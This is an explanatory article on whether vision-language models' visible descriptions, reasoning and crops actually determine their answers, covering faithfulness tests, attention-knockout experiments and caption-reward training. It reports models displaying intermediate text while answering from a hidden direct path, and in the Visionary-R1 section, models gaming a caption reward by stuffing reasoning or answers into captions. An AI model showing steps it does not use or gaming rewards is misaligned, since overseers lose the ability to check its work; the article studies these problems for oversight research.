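# Visible intermediate steps in vision-language models: descriptions, boxes, crops and robot plans

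## How a model can show its steps and still answer from the raw image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. People use VLMs to answer questions about photographs, charts and medical scans, and engineers have extended some of them to steer robots and cars. The model represents an image internally as lists of numbers, which people can't read as they would a sentence. Many designs therefore add a step that people can read, partly to raise accuracy and partly so that someone can check the work. The model may describe the picture, reason in writing, draw a box around the object in question or ask for an enlarged detail before it answers. A visible intermediate is anything the model produces or requests before its answer that a person can inspect.

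In most current designs, an overseer can only assume that the answer is based on the visible intermediate, because the image's number lists stay available while the model answers. The direct path is the route from those lists to the answer that doesn't pass through the visible intermediate. A bypass occurs when a model displays a description or a box but answers by the direct path, and it can look exactly like an answer that does rely on the description or box.

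### From pixels to image tokens

An image passes through two components before it reaches the language model. The image encoder divides the picture into small squares called patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). The adapter then converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. These converted vectors are the image tokens.

The simplest adapter is a single matrix. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced the LLaVA model, wrote it as

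$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v, \quad \text{with } Z_v = g(X_v)$$

Here $X_v$ is the image, $g$ the encoder, $Z_v$ the vectors it produces, $W$ the adapter's matrix and $H_v$ the image tokens, each with as many dimensions as one of the language model's word vectors. The first stage of training kept the encoder and the language model fixed and adjusted only $W$, on 595,000 images with captions, so that the language model would give the right caption a high probability. This objective only requires $W$ to produce vectors that make the caption likely, whether or not a person could read them.

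Later adapters vary this design. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 vectors, which a linear projection fits to the language model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a slightly more complex design. A small two-layer network merges each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into one image token, and additional vectors from three depths of the encoder go straight into the first three layers of the language model.

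From there on, the language model handles image tokens much as it handles words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the older Qwen 2.5 VL, describes the patch vectors as sitting in the model's context like the vector of any other token. At each layer, every position in the sequence takes in a weighted mixture of the contents of earlier positions, with the weights computed by attention. Every word of the answer, including the last, can therefore draw on the question, any text the model has already written, and any of the image tokens.

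Image tokens share a space with word vectors, but looking up the closest words is a poor way to read them. *Revisit What You See* (2025) scored the full vocabulary against 173,173 image tokens, and the top match named an object in the picture for only 2.03% of them. With thirty candidate words per token, the figure rose to 21.72%.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared image tokens with the vectors that words take on inside the language model when they occur in whole sentences. Across 15 models, this made 68% of image tokens interpretable, against 32% and 24% for two methods that use vocabulary entries without context. The test was generous, because GPT-5, acting as judge, passed a token if any of five candidate words fitted the patch, related to it loosely, or named something elsewhere in the image. The method produces short labels, such as "clocks" for a patch of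 a clock tower, which leave out a good deal of what a token can carry. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found that about 40% of image tokens carry nothing specific to the image, while a single one of the rest can encode an object's identity, colour, shape and lettering.

So image tokens are partly interpretable, and the tools for probing them are improving. But none of these methods produces a statement that an overseer could check or identifies which of the facts encoded together in the tokens the model will use for its answer.

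### Answering from the description, or beside it

Write $x$ for the image, $z$ for the visible intermediate and $a$ for the answer, and leave out the question, which is present throughout. In a text-only pipeline one model turns the image into text and a second model answers from the text:

$$p(z \mid x)\; p(a \mid z)$$

*An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA* (2021) used GPT-3, a language model without image input, to answer questions about photographs. A captioning model described each photograph, and GPT-3 could use only the visual information in that caption. In one example, the caption described people with umbrellas in a snowy parking lot. Given the caption and a question about the warmest temperature at which such weather can occur, GPT-3 answered 32 degrees.

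The guarantee is only that the answering model can't secretly consult the image. It can still ignore the caption and guess from the wording of the question. The captioning model also still works from vectors that people can't read, so the text shows what it reported but not why.

The hybrid design changes one term:

$$p(z \mid x)\; p(a \mid z, x)$$

The model writes $z$ and then answers from $z$ and the image together. The second term, $p(a \mid z, x)$, still contains $x$, which gives the model a direct path from the image to the answer. The model can ignore $z$ entirely, because the formula allows $p(a \mid z, x)$ to be the same for every $z$. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses the same factorisation for driving models, with a planned trajectory in place of the answer.

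Engineers keep $x$ there because captions lose information. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They trained one small model to write a rationale for a school science question and a second to answer using that rationale. Without any image input, the pair reached 78.57% accuracy, below the 81.63% of a text-only model that answered directly. In a sample of 50 errors, 56% were cases where the rationale included a made-up detail about the picture, such as which poles of two magnets faced each other. Adding captions to both stages raised accuracy to 79.37%, while adding the image encoder's vectors instead raised it to 85.31%.

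That last gain of almost seven points could have come mostly from better rationales or mostly from giving the answering model its own access to the picture. Both changed at once, so the comparison does not separate their effects. An overseer who reads the rationales needs to know which mattered more, because only the better rationales affect the answer through text the overseer can see.

The visible intermediates now in use are of five kinds:

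- a written description of the image;
- a chain of reasoning in text;
- a box or point that ties a word or claim to a place in the image, which is called grounding;
- a crop, meaning an enlarged detail that a tool returns at the model's request;
- a plan that a robot or vehicle model writes before it moves.

Written intermediate steps grew out of the caption pipelines of 2021 and 2022 and the two-stage design of Zhang and colleagues. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an older style, in which the model encodes the image once and reasons only in text, with a newer one, in which pictures can appear among the reasoning steps. Crops belong to the newer style. Because the model receives a crop as more image tokens, an overseer can look at the crop and see which region was returned, but not what information the model extracted from it.

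### Accurate, sufficient, faithful

Suppose a photograph shows a blue kettle and a shelf with four mugs, and someone asks how many mugs there are. A model writes "a blue kettle next to a shelf of mugs" and answers "four". The description is accurate but not sufficient to answer the question, because it doesn't say how many mugs there are. The model must have got the number from somewhere else, or guessed.

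If the model had written "a red kettle next to a shelf with four mugs", the description would have been inaccurate about the kettle but sufficient for the question. It would not necessarily have been faithful, though. An intermediate step is faithful if the model reached its answer through it, so that changing the step changes the answer accordingly. To test this, one would have to change "four" to "five", let the model finish, and see whether the answer became "five".

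The three properties require different checks. Checking accuracy means comparing the intermediate step with the image. Checking sufficiency means having another person or model try to answer from the intermediate step alone. Checking faithfulness requires an experiment on the model itself, because reading the step can't establish it.

An intermediate step is faithful if the model's answer depends on it, whether or not the step is accurate. A faithful but wrong step is in some ways more useful to an overseer than an accurate but unfaithful one. If a model miscounts the mugs in a photograph, writes that there are three, and answers "three" for that reason, anyone who compares the text with the photograph can find the mistake and fix the answer by correcting the written count. Correcting the count would not fix the answer if the model had not used it.

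The literature uses "faithfulness" for several different properties. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) require both that the text and the crops influence the answer and that each contain enough information to derive it. They also credit more correct crops with making the reasoning more faithful, so the one word covers influence, sufficiency and correctness. Foutter and colleagues do distinguish faithful reasoning from "functional" reasoning, which merely improves performance. But the faithfulness score they train on rates whether a driving model's text fits the scene and whether each step agrees with the next. They point out that a model could pass such a test with fully consistent text and still compute its action some other way; only a stricter condition, under which each step depends on nothing but the step before it, would rule this out.

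A reported gain in "faithfulness" may therefore mean better descriptions, more complete ones, or a closer tie between description and answer. From here on, "faithfulness" means only the last of these.

### What happens when someone changes the description

Researchers test for faithfulness with interventions, in which they alter one part of the process, hold the rest fixed and record the change in the answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues, for instance, replaced the crop that a model had requested with one from the wrong part of the image, without changing the text. In a second test they planted errors in the text and kept the original crops. The causal graph in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the effect of requesting a crop, which can influence the answer whatever the returned picture contains. A test of crops therefore has to separate the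 request from the picture.

The theory behind such tests comes from Pearl (2013), *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper dating from 2001 that asked how much of a cause's influence runs through an intermediate variable and how much bypasses it. To find the direct effect, one holds the intermediate constant and changes the cause. Holding a variable constant cannot isolate the indirect effect, so Pearl kept the cause at its baseline and set the intermediate to the value it would have taken had the cause been present. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied this method to written reasoning, with the problem as the cause and the reasoning chain as the intermediate. For a VLM, the cause is the image, the intermediate is the description, and the baseline is no image. The indirect effect is then what the model gains from the description produced with the image when the image itself is removed.

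An invented example shows how this can mislead. Imagine a model that answers the same set of questions under four conditions:

| What the model receives with the question | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Neither image nor description | 30% |
| True description only | 65% |
| Image and true description | 80% |
| Image and false description | 72% |

Giving the model both the image and its description raises its score by 50 points, from 30 to 80. The description alone raises it by 35 points, or 70% of that gain. The model could still answer from the raw image when it has both, so this result doesn't show that 70% of its performance depends on the description. An overseer who assumed it did would trust the descriptions more than the result justifies.

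In the last row, where the image is present but the description is false, accuracy falls by only 8 points. In most cases the model still answers correctly, even with a false description directly above its answer. So although the description is largely sufficient for answering the question, the answer hardly depends on it when the image is present.

The description adds 35 points when the image is absent and 8 when it is present. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) explains that an indirect effect can be defined with the cause absent or present, and that the two values can differ. With the image absent, the description is the only source of information and adds 35 points; opening the direct path then adds the other 15. In the opposite order, the direct path adds 42 points (from 30 to 72) even with a false description, and a true description adds the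 last 8. Both splits total 50 points. They differ because the two routes carry much the same information, so the one added first also accounts for the gain they share. An overseer of a hybrid model needs the figure measured with the image present, because that is how the model works.

The 8 points are still a rough measure. In Pearl's terms, the comparison requires the description the model would have written without the image, and a false description is not quite the same thing. A false description can pull the answer towards a particular error, or the model may ignore it because it conflicts with the image. A model may also treat text inserted by an experimenter differently from text it wrote itself.

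Average accuracy can also miss the effect of a description. If a false description moves a model from one wrong answer to another, accuracy stays the same. Counting how often the answer changes to the one the altered description implies is more informative. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) give a similar caution about their own method, which blocks attention to the image tokens partway through an answer. Unchanged accuracy does not show that the model made no use of the image, because individual answers can shift in both directions and other pathways can compensate. For example, the vectors at the question's words have already taken in content from the image by the time the model starts its description, and they remain available after attention to the image tokens is blocked.

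One cannot assume how the two effects compare in real models. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured how much a planted hint influenced the answers of text-only language models directly and how much it did so through the written reasoning. The direct effect was usually larger when the hint was in the prompt's metadata, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint consisted of black squares, though the balance also varied between models.

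A small indirect effect is not a defect by every standard. The invented model scores 15 points higher with the image than from its description alone, and it usually still answers correctly when the description is false. A user who wants only the right answer will count that as robustness. A text-only pipeline with the same descriptions would score only 65% and would go wrong wherever the description misstated the fact in question, but someone could find its errors by reading the text.

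## Describing the image before answering: Vision-SR1 and Visionary-R1

The easiest way to get a VLM to describe an image is to prompt it to do so. In *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), the model first wrote a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in a picture with their attributes and relations. It then answered with the graph, the image and the task as input. *Assessing GPT4-V on Structured Reasoning Tasks* (2023) used one prompt for both steps, instructing the model to describe what the question required from the image, such as the highest value of a red line on a chart, and then to reason from that description. Neither method needs training, and in both, the model still has the image as input when it answers.

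*The Role of Chain-of-Thought in Complex Vision-Language Reasoning Task* (2023) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with image input, with and without describing the image before answering. Describing it first raised one score from 46.25 to 68.75 and another from 69.25 to 75.25. For the second score, the paper also split the work over two turns. GPT-4V wrote the description, and then either GPT-4 reasoned from the text alone, scoring 78.75, or GPT-4V reasoned with the image still available, scoring 80.00. The descriptions were close to sufficient, since taking the image away lowered the score by only 1.25 points. These scores don't show whether GPT-4V relied on the descriptions when it also had the image.

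### Vision-SR1: a reward for descriptions that work without the image

A model prompted to describe an image may still describe it badly. Reinforcement learning could improve the descriptions, but it usually relies on an outcome-only reward, which scores the final answer and perhaps the format. Under such a reward, the model isn't penalized for a useless description as long as the answer is right.

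Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, gave the description a reward of its own. Each training example goes through the model twice:

1. The model receives the image and the question, and writes a description, a chain of reasoning and an answer.
2. The same model receives the question and its description, without the image, and writes new reasoning and a new answer.

If the second answer is right, the description earns a reward. Write $z$ for the description, $q$ for the question, $a^*$ for the correct answer and $f_\theta$ for the model in training:

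$$r_{\text{visual}} = \mathbb{1}\left[f_\theta(z, q) = a^*\right]$$

The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first pass's answer is rewarded in the same way, and each pass can also earn a bonus for following the required format. Li and colleagues call a description that passes "faithful", but in the terms used here it is only sufficient.

The method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to each question and training makes the better-than-average ones more likely. A response's advantage is the amount by which its reward beats the average. Li and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each pass:

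$$A_{\text{ans}} = \frac{r_{\text{ans}} - \mu_{\text{ans}}}{\sigma_{\text{ans}}}, \qquad A_{\text{visual}} = \frac{r_{\text{visual}} - \mu_{\text{visual}}}{\sigma_{\text{visual}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward, and the update weights the two advantages equally. Adding the rewards together instead would give a good description followed by a wrong answer the same score as a useless description followed by a right one.

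The paper is less clear about which tokens receive the credit. It defines $A_{\text{visual}}$ as weighting the tokens of the second pass, in which the model writes reasoning and an answer but no description. Taken literally, this means the update trains the model more to answer from descriptions than to write them. The implementation may differ from the notation, but some of the results fit this reading. On MATH-500, a set of text-only maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.8, against 68.2 for a model trained with the answer reward alone. Li and colleagues attribute such gains to an implicit reward for text-only reasoning.

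Vision-SR1 was trained on about 47,000 examples from 24 public datasets: 30.5% mathematics, 30% science knowledge and 39.5% general questions about images. The paper gives the overhead of the second pass as 10–15% in one place and roughly 20% in another. Its reported timings for 20 training steps on eight GPUs, 13 hours with the second pass and 10.5 without, give an overhead of 24%.

The table gives average scores over seven benchmarks. The middle column shows the scores of a model that Li and colleagues trained on the same data without the description reward.

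| Base model | Before reinforcement learning | Answer reward only | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the two Qwen models, most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and Vision-SR1 added 1.7 and 1.5 points. It improved MiMo-VL more. The gain was much larger on OmniSpatial, a test of spatial reasoning, where the Qwen 7B model scored 31.1 with the answer reward and 44.2 with Vision-SR1.

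The small average gains may not hold when other researchers run the evaluation. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, tested the 7B version of Vision-SR1 on a partly different set of eight benchmarks. It averaged 44.93, while their own model trained with plain GRPO averaged 45.46. The two models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, but it is a reason not to rely much on a gain of a point and a half.

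In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated, for each benchmark, the share of a model's errors that disappear when a stronger model supplies a description of the image. A reward for better descriptions should help most where that share is large. When they raised the weight of the description reward in Vision-SR1, they found no such systematic pattern. They point out that the method can still improve overall scores, but this result makes it harder to attribute the improvement to better perception.

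### Visionary-R1: caption, reasoning, answer

Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, had published a similar idea a few months earlier. They began with a failure. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with rewards for the answer and the format, the model learned to write short, empty reasoning that was good enough for easy training questions and fell apart on harder ones. They therefore required a detailed caption first, then reasoning, then the answer. A text-only model tries to answer the question from the caption, and the caption earns a reward if it succeeds:

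$$R = r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{format}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{caption}}$$

The text-only model is the language-model part of the VLM being trained, although Li and colleagues call it an external model. Xia and colleagues add the rewards into a single score for the whole response, which Li and colleagues later set out to avoid.

After training on 272,600 question-answer pairs, the model's score on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about images, rose from 61.5 to 69.4. On MMStar, a more general one, it rose from 52.4 to 66.5. Plain GRPO on the same data reached only 61.8 and 54.3. Xia and colleagues also ran smaller experiments that separate the effect of writing a caption from the effect of rewarding it. They trained on one dataset for the first two benchmarks in this table and on another for the last two:

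| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
| GRPO with a caption first | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
| The same with the caption reward | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

On all four benchmarks, requiring the caption added more than rewarding it did.

The reward did change what the captions contain. In one example, the image is a stem-and-leaf plot, which lists numbers by their tens digit and ones digit, and the question is how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes. The correct answer is zero. The model trained without the caption reward wrote a caption that explained how such plots work but gave none of the data. It then reasoned, correctly, that the row for 5 has no leaf 6. That fact isn't in the caption, so the model either got it from the image tokens or guessed. The model trained with the reward listed all eleven values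 in its caption, so a reader can check that 56 isn't among them. This makes the second caption more useful to an overseer, even one who doesn't know whether the model used it.

### Does the model use the description it wrote?

The description-only test samples an answer from the description alone, $p(a \mid z)$, while the model that people use also sees the image, $p(a \mid z, x)$. Vision-SR1 and Visionary-R1 both reward a description that is enough to answer the question, but neither penalises a model that writes such a description and then answers from the image tokens anyway.

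Miao and colleagues saw something like this during training. In their system, one model acts as both an Observer, which writes a caption for the question, and a Solver, which answers it. When the Solver received the image and the caption too early, it tended to ignore the caption and answer from the image. They therefore withheld the image from the Solver for the first 40 of 200 training steps. After that, the Solver receives both, and the Observer's reward is how often the Solver succeeds with the image present, which is a different test from the one in Vision-SR1. The Observer writes four captions for the same image and question, and a caption gains an advantage only if the Solver does better with it than with the others. If the Solver ignores captions altogether, all four score the same apart from chance. The reward is therefore useful only to the extent that captions affect answers, and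 it doesn't force the Solver to depend on them.

The second pass of Vision-SR1 might have a similar effect, since a model that practises answering from descriptions may also rely on them in the first pass. Only a test with falsified descriptions would show whether it does, and neither Li and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues report running one. Other researchers have run such tests on other models, and some have also supplied complete descriptions while blocking attention to the image. The next two sections cover those experiments.

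Li and colleagues compared attention before and after training and found that the model paid up to 10.2% more attention to image tokens in its early and late layers. They take the late increase as a sign that the model returns to the image while it produces its output. That would be an improvement in a model that otherwise guesses from the wording of the question, but it would also cast some doubt on the idea that the model can reason from the description alone. However, attention weights don't establish what an answer depends on.

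They also measured the language shortcut rate, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly despite an inadequate description. They counted a description as adequate if another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached the right answer when given the description and the question. For the 7B model, their table lists an average rate of 9.8% with the description reward and 10.1% without it, but the seven columns beside those figures average 8.7% in both cases. For the 3B model, the columns average 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it. On this evidence, the reward made little or no difference to the 7B model's shortcut rate.

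The 8.7% rate is a share of all questions, including those the model got wrong. Average accuracy on the same benchmarks was 52.2%, so about one in six correct answers came with a description from which Gemini could not recover the answer. The measure's name is too specific, because a model that gives a correct answer with an inadequate description may have guessed from the question's wording or read the answer directly from the image. The rate also misses every case in which the description was adequate but the model didn't use it.

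### Descriptions that contain the answer

Suppose the question asks for an angle in a diagram. If the description lists the given angles, a reader can follow and check the rest of the solution. A description that ends with "so the angle is 45 degrees" earns the same reward, because the second pass can copy the number. From that description, an overseer can learn what the model concluded but not which features of the diagram led to the conclusion.

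Xia and colleagues ran into this problem when they set a low value for GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the original model. The model wrote a short chain of reasoning where the caption belonged and left the reasoning section empty. Starting with a higher penalty and gradually reducing it mostly fixed this. They also added a filter to the caption reward. The text-only model first checks the caption for answers, explanations and words such as "because". If it finds any, it outputs "Hacking Sample" instead of an answer, and the caption gets no reward. They report no error rate for this filter, and it probably misses a fair amount because the model applying it is the language part of a 3-billion-parameter VLM.

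Li and colleagues report no such filter. Their prompt asks for a description "detailed enough that can lead to the correct answer", which comes close to asking the model to include the answer. Miao and colleagues use a separate language model to check for leakage and set the caption's reward to zero if the caption contains the answer.

Another control is to hide the question from the model while it writes the description. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) does so for this reason. *CapRL* (2025) rewards a caption based on how well a separate, text-only language model can use it to answer multiple-choice questions about the image, and *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video. Using a separate model also helps because a model that grades its own descriptions could in principle drift into wording that only it interprets correctly.

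When the question is hidden, the model has to describe everything that might matter. This may lower accuracy only modestly on standard benchmarks. Yang and colleagues had four VLMs describe images without seeing the question and then answer from their own descriptions. Average accuracy over 17 benchmarks was 0.1 to 3.4 points lower, depending on the model, than when the models answered from the image.

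No filter can separate description from answer completely. One of Xia and colleagues' examples is a question about the predicted online share of electronics sales in 2018. The expected answer, 23.2%, appears in the caption, as it would in any good caption of the chart. Deleting it would remove the one fact that an overseer needs to compare with the image. The filter is useful when the answer takes several steps to derive, but makes little sense when the model only has to read something off the image.

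### Questions that need no picture

A right answer in the second pass is weak evidence that the description is good if the model could have given that answer from the question alone. A blind baseline checks for this by giving the model only the question, without the image or the description, as in the first row of the invented example earlier. Neither paper reports a blind baseline for its description test.

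The omission matters less in training than in evaluation. About 42% of the Visionary-R1 training questions are multiple-choice, and with four options an empty caption would pass a quarter of the time by luck. But GRPO compares responses to the same question, so if every caption passes because the question gives the answer away, none gains an advantage. Lucky guesses add noise but don't favour any kind of caption over time. In evaluation, correct guesses bias the results. When Gemini correctly guesses an answer that the description doesn't support, Li and colleagues count the description as adequate, which lowers their shortcut rate. Guessable questions also reduce the small losses that Yang and colleagues measured, because they count as successes with or without the image.

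Even with a filter and a blind baseline, a description can come before the answer without contributing to it. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, has models describe each puzzle as if to someone who can't see it, then reason, then answer, all in one response. A judge model marks whether the description is correct, so correct descriptions can be compared with correct answers. The paper cautions that the description is an output, not the model's internal representation of the image, and that a reasoning model may have done some of the computation before writing it. The answer may already be settled when the description begins. Replacing the description with a false one and checking whether the answer changes would also expose this.

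### Letting the answering model ask

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't show what a failed description lacked. In *Clarification as Supervision*, Gkountouras and Titov (2025) let the answering model request a missing detail during training. They return to a text-only pipeline, where a small VLM writes a description for the question and a much larger language model (32 billion parameters) answers from it without access to the image. A frozen copy of the small VLM replies to any request. When the answer is right, the description gets a reward of 1 if the larger model made no request and 0.7 if it did. When the answer is wrong, the reward is 0. The larger model makes no requests in normal use, so the small VLM has to learn to include the details from the start.

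With Qwen2.5-VL-3B as the describer, average accuracy on seven mathematical benchmarks rose from 39.0% before training to 43.4% after it, compared with 40.3% after training with a plain right-or-wrong reward. When Gkountouras and Titov allowed questions again so they could count them, the larger model asked questions on 28.95% of the problems in the MathVision benchmark, compared with 40.69% after training with the plain reward. An overseer learns more from these questions than from a failed answer, because each one identifies something the description left out.

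They also argue that the remaining requests were the ones that mattered, because refusing them lowered accuracy on MathVision by 14.21 points. Their table doesn't support this. The 14.21 points are the difference between accuracy on all the problems (36.71%) and accuracy on those where the model asked and got no reply (22.50%). This difference shows that the model asked about harder problems, but not how much a reply would have helped.

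Like any text-only pipeline, this design has no direct path from the image to the answer. But the describer sees the question, so it can still put the answer into the description.

### What describing costs

Text descriptions omit some visual detail. On MathVista, the 3B model scored 64.5 when answering directly from the image. When the 32B model answered from the 3B model's descriptions, the score fell to 59.7, and training with clarification requests raised it to 63.8. On most of the other benchmarks, the larger model's reasoning more than made up for the lost detail. Miao and colleagues return the image to their Solver partly because geometric relations and overall layout are hard to describe in words.

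Descriptions also make every response longer. Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to choose between three formats: description, reasoning and answer; description and answer; or the answer alone. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59 tokens per response and got 85.6% right, while the version of Qwen3-VL built for long reasoning averaged 477 tokens and got 81.3%. On MathVista the shorter responses were less accurate, with 43.1% right at 489 tokens against 45.8% at 1,724. The responses are shorter because the models leave out reasoning as well as descriptions. Accuracy fell by 1–5% when Huang and colleagues removed the description-and-answer format, most of all on OCRBench, so descriptions did help on some questions.

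In a sample of 1,000 questions, 32.1% could be answered correctly with no description or reasoning. When a model answers one of those questions correctly, that is no evidence that the description it displays contributed to the answer.

Huang and colleagues trained their model with a reward that favours shorter formats, giving an extra 0.3 for a right answer after only a description and 0.5 for a right answer alone. They had to add a further bonus for using a variety of formats, because without it the model soon stopped writing descriptions and gave only answers.

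## When written text takes over from the image: an attention-blocking experiment

Once a VLM has written down the facts a question asks about, it could answer from its own text and stop using the image tokens. Osaka and colleagues tested when this happens in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (July 2026, revised October 2026). They blocked the model's attention to the image tokens at different points in its response and measured how many more answers were wrong. They mainly used Qwen2.5-VL-32B and repeated some of the experiments on InternVL3-14B.

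### How attention knockout works

At every layer, attention gives each earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Attention knockout forces the weights on the image tokens to zero:

$$w_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{where the block applies} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ in the response gives to position $j$, $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the vectors that attention compares, and $d$ is their dimension. The experimenter chooses the layer and the token (a word or piece of a word) from which the block applies. A block from token 0 covers the whole response, including any reasoning before the answer. With a block from token 64, the model writes the first 64 tokens with the image available and the rest without it.

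The block leaves earlier computation unchanged, so later positions can still attend to the vectors at the question's words and at the words already written, including any image content stored in those vectors.

The measure is the knockout loss, the accuracy that the block costs:

$$\text{knockout loss} = A_{\text{baseline}} - A_{\text{knockout}}$$

A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly without the block and 70% with it has a knockout loss of 20 percentage points. Each setup's baseline is its own accuracy without the block, so setups that differ in other ways have separate baselines.

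Removing the image tokens also pushes attention onto the remaining positions, which could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the image. In an earlier version of the paper, titled *Visual Access Boundaries in Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, Osaka and colleagues tested for this by sending the removed attention to a dummy position instead. The pattern of losses stayed the same.

### Short answers and step-by-step answers

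Most of the test images are drawings of coloured shapes, with questions such as how many blue objects there are. Osaka and colleagues told the model either to give only the final answer (the direct prompt) or to inspect the image and reason step by step in at most 120 words.

Step-by-step answers lost accuracy when the block covered the whole response, but direct answers lost little. Direct answers could still use the image because the question comes after it in the input, so the model can combine the two while it reads the question. Direct answers got worse when the block covered the question's positions from the early layers on.

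The earlier version of the paper had reported that accuracy dropped sharply for direct answers too, from 80% to 35% on colour counting, when attention to the image was blocked above layer 36 of 64. For the revision, the researchers blocked attention to the image separately from the question, the marker that opens the reply and the answer's own tokens. Blocking it from the question caused most of the drop.

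The two prompts differ in wording as well as in the responses they produce, so the researchers ran a control that kept the step-by-step instruction but forced the response to begin with "Answer:", which made the model answer at once. The loss seen with step-by-step answers disappeared, so the instruction alone didn't cause it. The same contrast appeared on TallyQA, a set of counting questions about photographs. But the block also disrupts more positions in a long response, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the reasoning's content.

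The step-by-step answers needed the image mainly near the start. On the synthetic counting questions, blocking attention to the image after 32 tokens still caused about two thirds of the initial loss, but blocking it after 64 tokens caused little. The earlier version reports a similar result for 100 yes/no questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Access to the image for roughly the first 32 tokens, and only in the first 28 layers, kept step-by-step accuracy within five points of its usual 80%.

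The timing fits two explanations. The model may use those early tokens to write down the relevant facts from the image, or it may take in the image early without writing those facts down and then draw on its internal vectors to produce the later text.

### Supplying the facts as text

To find out whether written facts can take the place of the image, Osaka and colleagues added a description to the prompt. They compared three kinds:

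- a complete description, which lists the colour, shape, size, location and angle of every object;
- a partial description, which is the same list with the colours withheld;
- an unrelated text with as many tokens as the complete description.

Blocking attention caused little loss on the counting questions with the complete description, but the loss remained with the partial or unrelated text. The unrelated text rules out length as the explanation, and the partial text shows that a detailed description of the scene doesn't help if it leaves out the attribute in question.

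A second design put the facts in an earlier turn of the conversation. The researchers first asked which quarter of the image contained the only red triangle. They supplied the correct reply, "lower_right", and then asked how many blue objects were in the same quarter. In one variant, the reply also listed the colour and shape of each object in that quarter, and in another it listed only the shapes.

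Of the three replies, only the one with colours kept the loss near zero. "Lower_right" is an accurate reply to the first question but isn't enough to answer the second, because it omits the colour. An overseer who sees a correct intermediate statement therefore has to check whether it contains the fact needed for the final answer.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, found the same division in longer conversations. They blocked the model from reading the stored image vectors after the first turn, with or without access to the assistant's earlier replies, and measured how well it predicted the next reference answer. The replies could replace the image for facts they contained, but not reliably for other facts. In their example, a photograph shows a mug and a clock, and the user first asks what is on the table. A reply about the mug doesn't help the model when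 the user later asks for the time.

In all these cases, the experimenters supplied the facts or the conversation already contained them. A model that has to write the facts itself may be unable to, even when its internal vectors contain them. In the earlier version of their paper, Osaka and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and it could recover an object's angle, size and location much better than the model could state them.

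They also gave the smallest model in the family the objects' attributes as text, without any image. Step-by-step reasoning then improved its counting for every attribute, including those where it had helped little when the model worked from the image. The model had trouble putting the attributes into words, not counting them. An overseer therefore can't conclude that the model lacks information about a fact just because the fact is missing from its written reasoning.

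### What the model takes in while reading the question

The two-turn design also let the researchers control whether the second question's tokens could attend to the image tokens. In one condition, this attention worked as usual. In the other, the researchers blocked it, though the response tokens could still attend to the image tokens until the knockout began.

When the earlier reply contained only "lower_right", blocking attention to the image from the start of the response caused a larger loss if the question's attention to the image was also blocked. The vectors at the question's words had evidently been carrying useful image content. Readers couldn't see this in the response, because the model had taken in that content before it wrote its first word.

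On GQA the effect was large enough to hide the response's dependence on the image. Even without a description, blocking the response's attention to the image caused little loss unless the question's attention to the image was also blocked. One GQA question asks for the colour of the rope a skier is holding. By the end of the question, the model has been given the object and attribute to look for, and it may already have found the answer.

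The response's own text could still explain part of the difference, because a model that reads the question with the image available may write a different response. Osaka and colleagues therefore replayed the same first 64 tokens of a response under both conditions and began the knockout at token 65. The loss was again larger when the question had been cut off from the image, regardless of which condition had produced the 64 tokens.

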